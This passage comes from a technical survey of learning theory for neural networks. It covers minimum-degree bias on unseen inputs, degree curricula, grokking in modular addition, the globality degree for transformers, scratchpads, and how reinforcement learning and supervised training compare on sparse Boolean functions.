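Trained networks tend to return x₂. The reason is easiest to see in a random features model, a two-layer network with a frozen random first layer. If the second-layer weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit the data. A monomial of k bits has a coefficient of size about d^(−k/2) in a random neuron, so producing it at full strength takes squared weights that add up to about d^k. Ignoring constants, the mixture therefore requires

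(1 − c)²·d + c²·d²,

which is smallest at c = 1/(d + 1). For d = 15 the solution contains about 0.06 of x₁x₂ and 0.94 of x₂, and for d = 1,000 almost nothing of x₁x₂ remains.

The effect depends on the activation function. With σ(t) = t², single bits and pairs have coefficients of the same size, so nothing biases the model towards x₂. With ReLU, products of three bits have coefficients as small as those of products of four, which weakens the effect.

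### The minimum-degree solution

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) extended this calculation to any set of missing patterns of the relevant bits. In this setting, training covers all of one part of the input space and none of the rest, and the test uses only the rest.

The minimum-degree solution is the function that fits the training inputs with the smallest sum of squared coefficients on monomials of degree d. Ties are broken by the smallest sum at degree d − 1, and so on down to degree 0. This solution is unique, because if two functions tied at every degree, their average would also fit the data and have a smaller sum at some degree.

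| Target | Missing inputs | Minimum-degree solution |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ | x₁ = −1 | x₂ + x₃x₄ |
| x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| Majority of three | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) |
| x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₁x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ |

When x₁ and x₂ are never both −1, the product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always zero in training, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 can replace x₁x₂ wherever x₁x₂ occurs. On the missing inputs, this expression equals −3, while x₁x₂ equals 1. For majority, the correct output on the missing inputs is −1 because the first two votes are both −1, but the solution outputs 1 or −3, depending on the third vote. In the last row, the solution is the negative of the target on every missing input.

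The theorem covers random features models whose activation function has non-zero Hermite coefficients up to degree P. Such a model converges to the minimum-degree solution if the number of relevant bits stays fixed while first the width and then d go to infinity.

For networks that also train their first layer, the proofs cover only linear networks and linear targets. Suppose the target is 1 + 2x₁ and x₁ is always +1 in training, so every label is 3. In ordinary linear regression, the constant and the weight on x₁ receive identical gradients, so both reach 1.5 if they start at zero. In a deeper linear network with small initial weights, the last layer's bias initially grows at a constant rate. x₁ affects the output only through products of small weights, so its overall weight barely changes before the bias reaches 3. Abbe and colleagues proved this for networks that keep each input separate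 and, under a condition on the initial weights, for fully connected networks with two layers. They conjectured it for deeper fully connected networks.

### Transformers and other architectures

No theorem covers transformers. Lintilhac (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, notes that the evidence for the minimum-degree hypothesis came from experiments and much simpler architectures. The 2024 paper's experiments used 15-bit inputs and transformers in which every position could draw on every other. After training on all permitted strings, these transformers came very close to the minimum-degree solution on three targets. A fully connected network with four hidden layers and a two-layer network in the mean-field regime showed a "leaky" version of this behaviour. They learned mostly the low-degree function but kept part of the high-degree term, and large learning rates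 could increase that part.

The effect also depends on irrelevant bits. A transformer almost recovered the product of four bits, one of them frozen, when the input contained only those four. When the input was slightly longer, it returned the product of the three unfrozen bits.

Attention lets a transformer's positions exchange information, and language models usually restrict it so that each position can draw only on earlier ones. When this restriction was the only source of information about position, what the network learned depended on where the target's two bits stood. When they were the first two of 16 bits and the first was frozen, the network learned 0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂. For most other placements, it learned the unfrozen bit almost exactly.

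Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, repeated some of these tasks. When the pattern (−1, −1) was missing from the training set, a standard transformer got every seen input of the two-bit parity right and every unseen input wrong. They then added a trainable mask to the attention step, whose starting values favoured connections between the two relevant bits. Accuracy on unseen inputs rose from 0% to 100% for the parity and from about 60% to 100% for the majority of three bits.

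Building the same pattern into the transformer's other initial weights left the parity result at 0%, because training erased the pattern. The mask works only if the designer already knows which bits interact. The experiment shows that architecture can change what a network does on unseen inputs, but the network did not learn the rule by itself.

### How large the error is when one bit is frozen

In 2022 Abbe and colleagues had already derived a formula for the error after training with a frozen bit. The target can be written as f = A + x_k·B, where A and B do not depend on x_k. If x_k is always +1 in training, the examples determine only the sum A + B. If the network returns this sum on every input, its output is correct when x_k = +1 and off by 2B when x_k = −1. Half the average squared error over all inputs is then E[B²], which is the influence of bit k. For a target with values ±1, the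 influence is the probability that flipping the bit changes the label.

In pointer value retrieval, this error can be avoidable in principle. Suppose x₁ is the pointer, and the label is x₂x₃ if x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. If x₂ is fixed at +1 in training, the minimum-degree solution returns x₃ when x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ when x₁ = −1, and its error is ½. A function that returned 0 whenever x₂ = −1 would have half that error. A learner could even get every label right by assuming that both windows follow the same rule, since the training data still show that the label in the second window is the product of its two bits. The minimum-degree solution does not use this regularity.

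In the main experiment, three pointer bits selected one of eight windows of up to three consecutive data bits, and the label was the majority vote in that window. Abbe and colleagues froze each of the eight data bits in turn and averaged 40 runs. The first data bit lies in only one window, so its influence is 1/8 · ½ = 0.0625. The third lies in three windows and has influence 0.1875. The errors of a fully connected network and a transformer closely matched the influences. The errors of the MLP-Mixer, which alternates between mixing information across positions and within them, followed the same trend with an offset. When the third data bit was frozen, the MLP-Mixer gave about equal weight to that bit and to the constant.

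### Longer inputs

A common test of reasoning is to train on short problems and test on long ones. For parities of ±1 bits, the number of −1s can serve as the length, since multiplying by +1 leaves a product unchanged. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃ and each training input has at most one −1. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 fits all of these inputs, since it equals 1 if all three bits are +1 and −1 if one of them is −1. If two of them are −1, the function gives −3, but the product is 1.

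Abbe and colleagues proved that if the training set consists of all inputs with at most r entries equal to −1, exactly one function of degree r or less fits it. When the target is a product of k bits, this function's average squared error over all inputs is larger than C(k−1, r)². With k = 15 and r = 6, that bound is about 9 million, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

The theorem describes the minimum-degree solution, so it explains the failure of real networks only as far as they approximate that solution. A fully connected network trained on the product of 15 bits showed a more gradual effect. As the permitted number of −1s fell, the coefficient of the full product shrank and those of shorter products grew.

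### The degree curriculum

The same low-degree substitutes can help a network to learn a parity. For x₁x₂x₃, raising the permitted number of −1s one at a time gives this sequence:

| Permitted number of −1s | Minimum-degree solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 |
| 2 | x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 1 |
| 3 | x₁x₂x₃ |

A network trained in these stages starts with a linear target, from which it can identify all three relevant bits. In the second stage it has to learn products of pairs of these bits, and in the third the product of all three. The curriculum in effect turns a leap-3 target into a staircase.

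The degree-curriculum algorithm sorts a fixed training set by the number of −1s. It trains the network first on inputs with at most r₁ of them until the loss falls below a threshold, then on those with at most r₂, and so on until it uses all the data. Abbe and colleagues tested it on the product of all 16 bits, with limits of 4, 8, 12 and 16, and on the product of all 30 bits, raising the limit by one each time. In both cases the same fully connected network needed fewer examples with the curriculum than without. For 30 bits, ordinary training failed even with 100,000 examples.

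The method needs examples with few −1s. About 4% of all 16-bit strings have at most four −1s, but only about one in 35 million 30-bit strings has at most one. A small uniform sample would therefore contain no examples for the early stages, and the researchers expected a version that requests its own inputs to work better.

### Inputs that are not bits

*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) examines what happens when inputs lack the property x² = 1, which holds for ±1 bits. In its simplest example, the target is the constant 1 and x₁ = 1 throughout training, so the functions 1 and x₁ both fit the data. The other coordinates can each take at least three values. As the input dimension d grows, a random features model with activation (1 + t)² converges to 3/5 + (2/5)x₁ rather than to the minimum-degree solution, 1.

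Each neuron computes (1 + b + ⟨w, x⟩)², which contains a constant close to 1, the term 2w₁x₁ and a term wᵢ²xᵢ² for every coordinate. With bits, the squares only add to the constant, which is much larger than the coefficient 2w₁ of x₁, so the fit uses the constant. If xᵢ² varies, the second layer has to cancel all the square terms. Their coefficients add up to almost exactly 1 in every neuron, so cancelling them also removes nearly all of the constant. The remaining constant has a mean square of about 6/d across neurons, compared with 4/d for the coefficient of x₁, and the solution divides the target between the constant and x₁ in the ratio 6 to 4. A simulation with d = 15 gave 0.62 for the constant and 0.37 for x₁. The coefficient on x₁ was only 0.007 with a sigmoid and 0.43 with ReLU.

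The minimum-degree result still holds if the inputs are roots of unity, the n complex numbers e^(2πik/n). The values +1 and −1 are the case n = 2. Distinct monomials in such inputs are again uncorrelated, and Pushkin and colleagues proved that random features models find a solution of minimum degree as d grows. The result also holds for arbitrary real inputs if d stays fixed, the random first-layer weights shrink towards zero, and the activation function is a polynomial with no missing terms. In that case, the solution can still depend on the frozen coordinate despite having minimum degree.

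For transformers the picture is mixed. Pushkin and colleagues trained one on x₁x₂ with 15 inputs from {−1, 0, 1}, where x₁ or x₂ was always 1. The linear function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits these data. The transformer instead settled very close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

This polynomial has degree 4, but on these inputs it equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. So degree is a poor measure of how easily a transformer learns a function when inputs take more than two values. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the coefficients had not settled after 6 million steps.

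### Modular addition and delayed generalisation

Another much-studied task with missing inputs is addition modulo p. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. It trains on a random subset of the p² possible pairs and is tested on the rest. Unlike with the frozen bit, every number usually appears in training, and only some combinations are missing.

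The task is sparse in a Fourier basis made of waves. Any function of a and b is a weighted sum of the p² waves e^(2πi(ja + kb)/p). The function that equals 1 if the answer is c, and 0 otherwise, is

(1/p) · Σ_k e^(2πik(a + b − c)/p),

which uses only the p waves with j = k. For p = 23 these are 23 out of 529. For p = 2 the waves are the monomials 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, and the task is the parity of two bits.

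Networks trained on part of the table often fit that part long before they do well on the rest, a delay known as grokking. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reports a two-layer network trained on 158 of the 289 pairs for p = 17. It got all the training pairs right after about 400 steps but took about 10,500 to reach 90% accuracy on the others. This was a single run, started from unusually large weights to make the network memorise first.

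### Competition among frequencies

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo p = 23, and described both the final network and how training reaches it. After training, each neuron had a single frequency k and a phase φ, which varied from neuron to neuron. Its weight on the input number j was proportional to cos(2πkj/p + φ), and its weight on the answer j was proportional to cos(2πkj/p + 2φ).

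If the activation is a square, multiplying out these cosines gives a term proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − j)/p), which is largest at the correct answer j = a + b. The terms that depend on φ cancel when many neurons have evenly spread phases. For p = 23 and a different from b, summing over all frequencies gives a score, up to a common factor, of 10.5 for the correct answer, 4.75 for 2a and 2b modulo 23, and −1 for every other number.

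ReLU works because its even part, ½|t|, plays the role of the square. After training, He et al. could replace ReLU with |t| or t² without losing any accuracy. With t or t³, which have no even part, accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing.

Every neuron starts as a random mixture of all 11 frequencies. He et al. proved that, with squared activations and small starting weights, the frequencies in a neuron at first grow independently of one another. A frequency grows faster if it starts with larger weights and if its output phase is close to twice its input phase. Its growth also speeds up as it gets larger, so the frequency with the best start soon becomes much larger than the others. They compare this to a lottery in which the initial weights are the tickets.

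This analysis concerns training on the whole table. To study grokking, they trained on 75% of it and used strong weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. The training then went through three stages:

1. The network memorised. The weights grew quickly, and each neuron kept a mixture of frequencies that fitted the training pairs. The network learned pairs first if their mirror image was also in the training set. Since it received only the sum of the two inputs' codes, it also got a test pair (a, b) right if it had trained on (b, a), but it failed on pairs that were new in both orders.
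2. The strongest frequency in each neuron continued to grow while weight decay pruned the others, and the test loss fell sharply.
3. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay became the dominant force and slowly brought test accuracy close to 100%.

With 75% of the table in the training set, just under three quarters of the test pairs also appear there in reverse order, so test accuracy alone overstates how much a network has generalised. The description of the three stages is based on measurements, not a theorem.

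### Why waves appear at all

He and colleagues write the weights as sums of waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from the training data. While the weights are small, the leading part of the gradient depends on the data only through simple statistics. For each first number a, these include a p × p table of how often each second number b occurs with each answer. In modular addition, the answer is a places after b, wrapping around at p, so the table is a cyclic shift by a.

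Shifting a wave e^(2πirs/p) along the clock only multiplies it by a constant. The waves are therefore eigenvectors of all the shifts at once, and writing the weights in terms of waves splits the training equations into a separate set for each frequency. Let u, v and w be a neuron's strength at one frequency for the first input, the second input and the output. If the three phases match, each strength grows at the rate C times the product of the other two, minus λ times itself, where λ is the weight decay and C a constant. When all three equal m,

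dm/dt = C·m² − λ·m.

Without weight decay, this is the equation for finding three bits at once, in which a small head start decides the outcome. With weight decay, a strength grows only if it starts above λ/C, and otherwise shrinks to zero. The penalty set a similar threshold in the network of squaring neurons.

Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the table for p = 113 and replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones.

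| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, including the random ones, and fails on the test pairs |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all training labels and gets nearly all test pairs right |
| 0.0005 | Gets the test pairs right and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Does not converge |

In a smaller test with p = 7 and 50 neurons, the researchers compared real training with their simplified equations, starting both from the same weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right frequency for 93% of those neurons. The equations keep only the leading terms for small weights, and the researchers do not claim that they hold throughout training.

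The method also predicts the structure for other operations. For the bitwise XOR of two numbers from 0 to 63, the common eigenvectors form the Hadamard basis, which consists of the 64 products of subsets of a number's six bits. These products are the monomials of the Fourier-Walsh expansion. As predicted, trained networks developed neurons concentrated on single elements of this basis, and test accuracy rose as these neurons appeared.

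### Progress while the loss is flat

Training continues during the delay before generalisation. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained two-layer networks with p = 31 and examined steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window they fixed in advance. In all 20 runs, the networks got every training pair right throughout, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

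At intervals during training, they also fitted a new output layer to the training pairs, without putting it into the network. It reached 90% accuracy on the held-out pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did. The hidden layer therefore contained the features needed for the unseen pairs before the network's own output layer could use them correctly. This resembles the hidden progress on sparse parities, where the relevant weights grow well before the loss falls.

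Their first-layer updates, apart from weight decay, have the same length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. The accompanying theorems assume specially constructed starting weights. Other researchers attribute the delay in generalising to shrinking weights, to competition between memorising and generalising parts of the network, or to a shift from kernel-like training to feature learning. According to surveys cited in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), several of these mechanisms can coexist.

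### Sums of more numbers

A network that generalises to new pairs may still fail on longer sums. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies two-layer networks that receive the number of times each value occurs in a list and must output the sum modulo p. A ReLU network without biases cannot be correct for two list lengths that leave different remainders modulo p. If a list consists of the number 1 repeated m times, its input is m times the input for a single 1. All the network's scores are therefore multiplied by m, so the same answer has the highest score for every m. But the correct answer is the remainder of m modulo p, which differs between the two lengths.

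A network with sine activations and biases needs only two neurons to compute the sum of a list modulo p, whatever the list's length. One neuron computes the sine of 2π/p times the sum, and the other computes the cosine. Adding a multiple of p to the sum changes neither value. For each possible answer c, the output layer combines the two values into cos(2π(sum − c)/p), which is largest when c is correct. In experiments, trained sine networks stayed nearly perfect on lists far longer than those in training, while ReLU networks fell to chance accuracy.

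## Do transformers obey the same limits, and do intermediate steps help?

Most of the theorems so far concern fully connected networks, but current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and turns each into a vector that encodes the symbol and its position. Each layer then updates every vector using a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. This operation is called attention. A language model uses the last vector to compute the probability of each possible next token, and it produces text by adding one token at a time.

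Abbe and Sandon's lower bound for random dense parities holds for any architecture, including transformers. But the inputs to transformers are rarely uniform bits. They are usually tokens that come from a large alphabet and depend on one another. The symmetry arguments of earlier sections also require that reordering the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, which fails for text because most reorderings of a sentence are not sentences. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a measure of difficulty that applies to any distribution of tokens in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*.

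### The globality degree

Let X be a sequence of d tokens and Y the correct answer. The globality degree is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X_S, histogram of X; Y) ≥ 1/d^c for some constant c.

Here X_S stands for the tokens at the positions in S, and the histogram records how often each token occurs in the whole sequence, but not where. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the tokens and the histogram reveal about the answer and is zero if they reveal nothing. The definition includes the histogram because a transformer that ignores positions can easily average over all its inputs. The full parity has low globality because the histogram gives the number of −1s, which determines the parity.

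For a product of k uniform bits out of d, with k at most d/2, any k − 1 bits are independent of the answer, and Abbe and colleagues give the globality as k. Strictly, it is slightly lower, because knowing k − 1 of the relevant bits and the total number of −1s gives a slight hint about the last bit. The difference hardly matters, because the theory only distinguishes constant globality from globality that grows with d.

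The main example is the cycle task, in which the model must decide whether a path connects two vertices of a graph. The input is a list of 2m directed edges. In half of the inputs, the edges form two separate cycles of length m, with one queried vertex in each. In the other half, they form a single cycle of length 2m, with the queried vertices m steps apart. Any m − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least m. A set of m edges settles the question only if it forms a complete cycle or an unbroken path, which for m = 12 happens about once in 208,000 cases.

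Graphs with random edges are much easier. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on graphs with 24 vertices and 24 random edges, and it reached about 80% accuracy. A simple rule is about as accurate. It predicts "not connected" if no edge leaves the first vertex or no edge enters the second, and "connected" otherwise. On new graphs made only of cycles, where this rule is useless, the transformer always predicted "connected" and was right half the time.

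### What happens at high globality

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality is constant. The conjecture covers polynomial-size transformers with Gaussian initial weights and position vectors, in which every position can attend to every other. It excludes some unusual input distributions, such as those in which a single input is common enough to memorise.

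They proved that learning fails for one version of the cycle task. The graph has either three cycles of length m or one cycle of length 3m, and the input lists the edges in m blocks of three. Each block connects three vertices to the next three in some order, and so defines a permutation of three items. The graph has three cycles exactly when applying the m permutations in order returns every item to its place.

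The proof again uses symmetry, this time under reordering of the blocks, because random position vectors make all positions equivalent. Carrying out permutations in a different order usually changes the result. When Abbe and colleagues swapped random pairs of neighbouring blocks, the average squared correlation between the old and new labels was at most 8 · 2^(−m/3), or about 7 · 10⁻⁹ for m = 90. As in the earlier lower bounds, polynomially small noise or rounding is then enough to prevent gradient descent on the average loss from learning the target.

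In the 2024 experiments, transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters trained on the original cycle task, with 512 fresh graphs per step. The number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with m, and the smallest model did not learn m = 7 within 100,000 steps. Adding smaller graphs to the training set made the same task learnable, and accuracy on m = 7 began to rise within 30,000 steps. The smaller graphs lower the globality of the training mixture, much as biased bits make parities easier to learn.

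The theorem does not quite match these experiments, in which each position could attend only to earlier ones. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that extending the theory to such models is an open problem. Abbe and colleagues expect restricted attention to make some functions of high globality learnable, because the first few positions then depend on only a few tokens.

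The full parity is a harder test for the other half of the conjecture. Abbe and colleagues expect that some transformer can learn it by averaging the inputs and memorising the answer for each of the d + 1 possible averages. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that small transformers failed to fit even their training data on parity. This does not refute the conjecture, because other initial weights might work, as they do for fully connected networks. The paper also compared seven other theories of transformers and found that predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that a task is easy.

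Globality also describes only the first improvement over guessing, so the sum of x₁ and a dense parity has globality 1 even though its leap grows with d. Abbe and colleagues leave a "globality leap" for later work.

### Scratchpads

A scratchpad is a series of intermediate results that a model writes before its answer. Its globality is the largest globality of any step, where each step may use the input and everything written so far. For the product x₁x₂⋯x_k, the scratchpad can list the partial products

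x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃, …, x₁x₂⋯x_k.

Each partial product in the scratchpad is the previous one times a single bit, so the globality is 2 for any k. With this scratchpad, transformers learned the product of the first half of the bits in relatively few training steps, for inputs of up to 400 bits.

For the cycle task, the scratchpad follows the edges from one queried vertex until it reaches the other or returns to the start. Its globality is 3 because the current vertex and the two ends of one edge in the list are enough to predict the next vertex. With 24 edges, a fixed edge is the right one only 1 time in 24, but the definition requires no more than that. Transformers learned the task easily with this scratchpad.

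These scratchpads work because the training data contain the correct steps. Abbe and colleagues also considered an "agnostic" scratchpad, where the model can write anything and the loss depends only on the final answer. They proved that a transformer with an agnostic scratchpad of polynomial length still fails on the three-cycle task. The extra space lets the model compute more, but, as before, the gradient contains almost no information about the target.

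Training on correct intermediate steps does not guarantee that a model can solve longer problems. In one experiment, all graphs had 24 vertices, but the path in the scratchpad was 6 steps long in training and 12 in the test. The model was perfect on the training distribution but failed on the test, which Abbe and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the number of steps.

Their remedy is an "inductive" scratchpad, which presents every step to the model as the same problem. Markers separate the steps, and an attention mask hides everything except the question and the previous step. The positions are renumbered so that the tenth step looks just like the second. For parity, each step contains the position of the next bit, its value and the parity so far. The table shows how far beyond the training lengths this method worked.

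| Task | Training length | Test length reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle task, steps along the path | 6 | 12 |
| Parity, bits | up to 30 | 50 to 55, depending on the run |
| Addition, digits scattered among blanks | up to 10 | 18 |
| Addition, numbers shifted at each step | up to 4 | 26 |

The results for addition are medians over ten runs. Other methods had extended addition from 10 digits to 12 and from 40 to 65, but with different models and input formats, so the comparison is only rough. The inductive method depends on the input format. For parity, the bits were scattered over 60 positions, so the model had seen every position during training. The method also requires knowing a step-by-step solution in advance.

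### Scratchpads and staircases

The partial products in the parity scratchpad are the terms of the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_k. In both cases, the training labels contain short products that make the long one learnable. But a staircase target gives only the sum of the terms, so the network has to separate them and build the longer products in its own layers. With a scratchpad, each product has its own label, and the model can read the previous product as an input. Deep networks trained on complete sets of intermediate labels, as in Daniely's theorem, also get separate labels during training, but they must compute all the steps internally.

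Each scratchpad step is slightly harder to find than a step of the staircase because it multiplies the previous result by a new bit, and this two-bit parity is uncorrelated with either factor alone. Steps that combine more bits need more samples. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain in which every step is a parity of three bits. If, as conjectured, a k-bit parity requires about d^(k/2) samples, each step needs about d^1.5 of them, or some 32,000 for d = 1,000. The paper uses this to explain why supervised training with a number of samples proportional to the length of the problem learns nothing about the steps after the first.

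### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

A model can learn intermediate steps through supervised fine-tuning, where the loss compares its output with a worked solution, or through reinforcement learning, where it generates its own steps and receives rewards for them. In *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn sparse Boolean functions either way, but that the order in which it learns the steps may depend on the method.

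Their theorems cover the parity, AND and OR of k bits, where k is a power of 2. The solution combines the relevant bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one is left. For k = 16, the four steps contain 8, 4, 2 and 1 tokens. The model has to learn which two tokens of the previous step each new token depends on.

Suppose a new token should equal the parity xᵢxⱼ of two of the m tokens from the previous step. Attention is uniform at first, so the model receives only the tokens' average a, and it outputs +1 with probability a². The gradient on the attention to position p then depends on the average of a · xᵢxⱼ · x_p over inputs. For independent bits, this is 1/m if p is i or j, and zero otherwise. Since the attention weights must add up to 1, training raises the two relevant ones and lowers the rest. With m = 20 and a step size of 3, one update that uses only the sign of the gradient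 raises the attention on each relevant bit from 0.05 to 0.49, close to the ideal value of 0.5.

Whether the later steps can learn at the same time depends on the feedback they receive.

| Training method | Correct value for each step | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, reward for every step | Computed from the model's own previous step | All steps in one update |
| Supervised, with the correct earlier steps as input | Computed from the correct earlier steps | All steps in one update |
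| Supervised, with the model's own earlier steps as input | Computed from the original input | One step per update |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the final answer only | None for intermediate steps | Hard for parity |

In the third case, a correct value for step 3 is useless until the model produces a correct step 2. In the first, the reward depends only on whether step 3 follows from whatever step 2 the model wrote. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the order of learning depends more on the feedback than on the choice between reinforcement learning and supervised training. Reinforcement learning can also proceed one step at a time if the rewards use values computed from the original input. They confirmed both patterns experimentally on the parity of 16 bits out of 20, with 50,000 training inputs.

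The negative result for final rewards resembles the theorem on agnostic scratchpads. If the target is a random parity on d bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has an average squared length of at most M/2^d, where M bounds the model's gradients. The 2^d counts all parities on d bits, most of which are dense. Only 4,845 parities use exactly 16 of 20 bits, so the same argument gives a much weaker bound for them.

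The positive theorems rely on assumptions that help the model considerably. A fixed mask lets each step use only the previous step's tokens, and the designer chooses an activation function that suits the target, such as a square for parity. The gradients are averaged over all inputs, so the theorems do not establish how many examples are needed. Lyu and colleagues extended the analysis to chains that add one bit at a time, with a looser mask.

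### Fully connected networks and transformers on noisy parities

Without intermediate steps, transformers do not necessarily learn parities better than simpler networks. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared a transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), or fully connected network, on parities of half of the input bits. In some experiments, some of the labels were wrong. Both models had three layers and trained with the Adam optimiser on batches of 256 examples, usually for 10,000 steps. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and a different learning rate and regularisation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention.

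Without label noise, both models reliably learned inputs of up to 16 bits from 8,000 training examples. Increasing the data to 80,000 examples raised the MLP's limit to 22 bits but made the transformer worse. The table shows the transformer's training and test accuracy for d = 18. The longer schedule has 1.25 times as many steps as examples.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | Test | Longer schedule: training | Test |
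|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Fresh at every step | 50% | 50% | – | – |

The two schedules are identical for 8,000 examples, so the gap between 76% and 71% shows how much results vary between runs. The transformer memorised small training sets but could not fit large ones in 10,000 steps. More steps solved this problem at 18 bits, but at 22 bits the transformer still reached only 77% training accuracy on 240,000 examples, against 90% on 24,000, despite ten times as many steps.

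The theory of online SGD does not explain why repetition helps. Using a batch twice is known to help, but that result does not extend to ±1 labels, so it does not explain the effect either. Paren suggests that more varied data weaken the signal in the gradient relative to the noise, but does not test this. Starting with a small part of the data also helped. Of the schedules Paren tried on 80,000 examples, the best used only a tenth of the examples for the first 90% of training.

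These parities involve a large share of the input bits, but the inputs are short, so growth rates for large d are a poor guide to how many samples they need. For a parity of nine bits out of 18, the formula d^(k−1) gives about 10¹⁰ samples, yet there are only 48,620 possible parities of that size. An MLP with about 2,000 parameters learned parities on inputs of up to 18 bits from 2.56 million fresh examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 parameters struggled with 8 bits.

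When Paren added label noise, whether the MLP or the transformer did better depended on the size of the problem. The MLP often memorised the wrong labels, while the transformer was less sensitive to noise but more sensitive to the number of bits. Paren attributes both effects to the transformer's stronger preference for simple functions, which fits the low-degree solutions that transformers find when some inputs are missing.

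This preference can also stop a transformer from learning the best rule. In one experiment, each input contained five short parities that matched the label 60% of the time and a longer one that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, the transformer and an MLP both fitted nearly all the training labels but usually failed to use the reliable parity once its input had ten or more bits. Fresh examples at every step improved the MLP's results, while the transformer often did worse.
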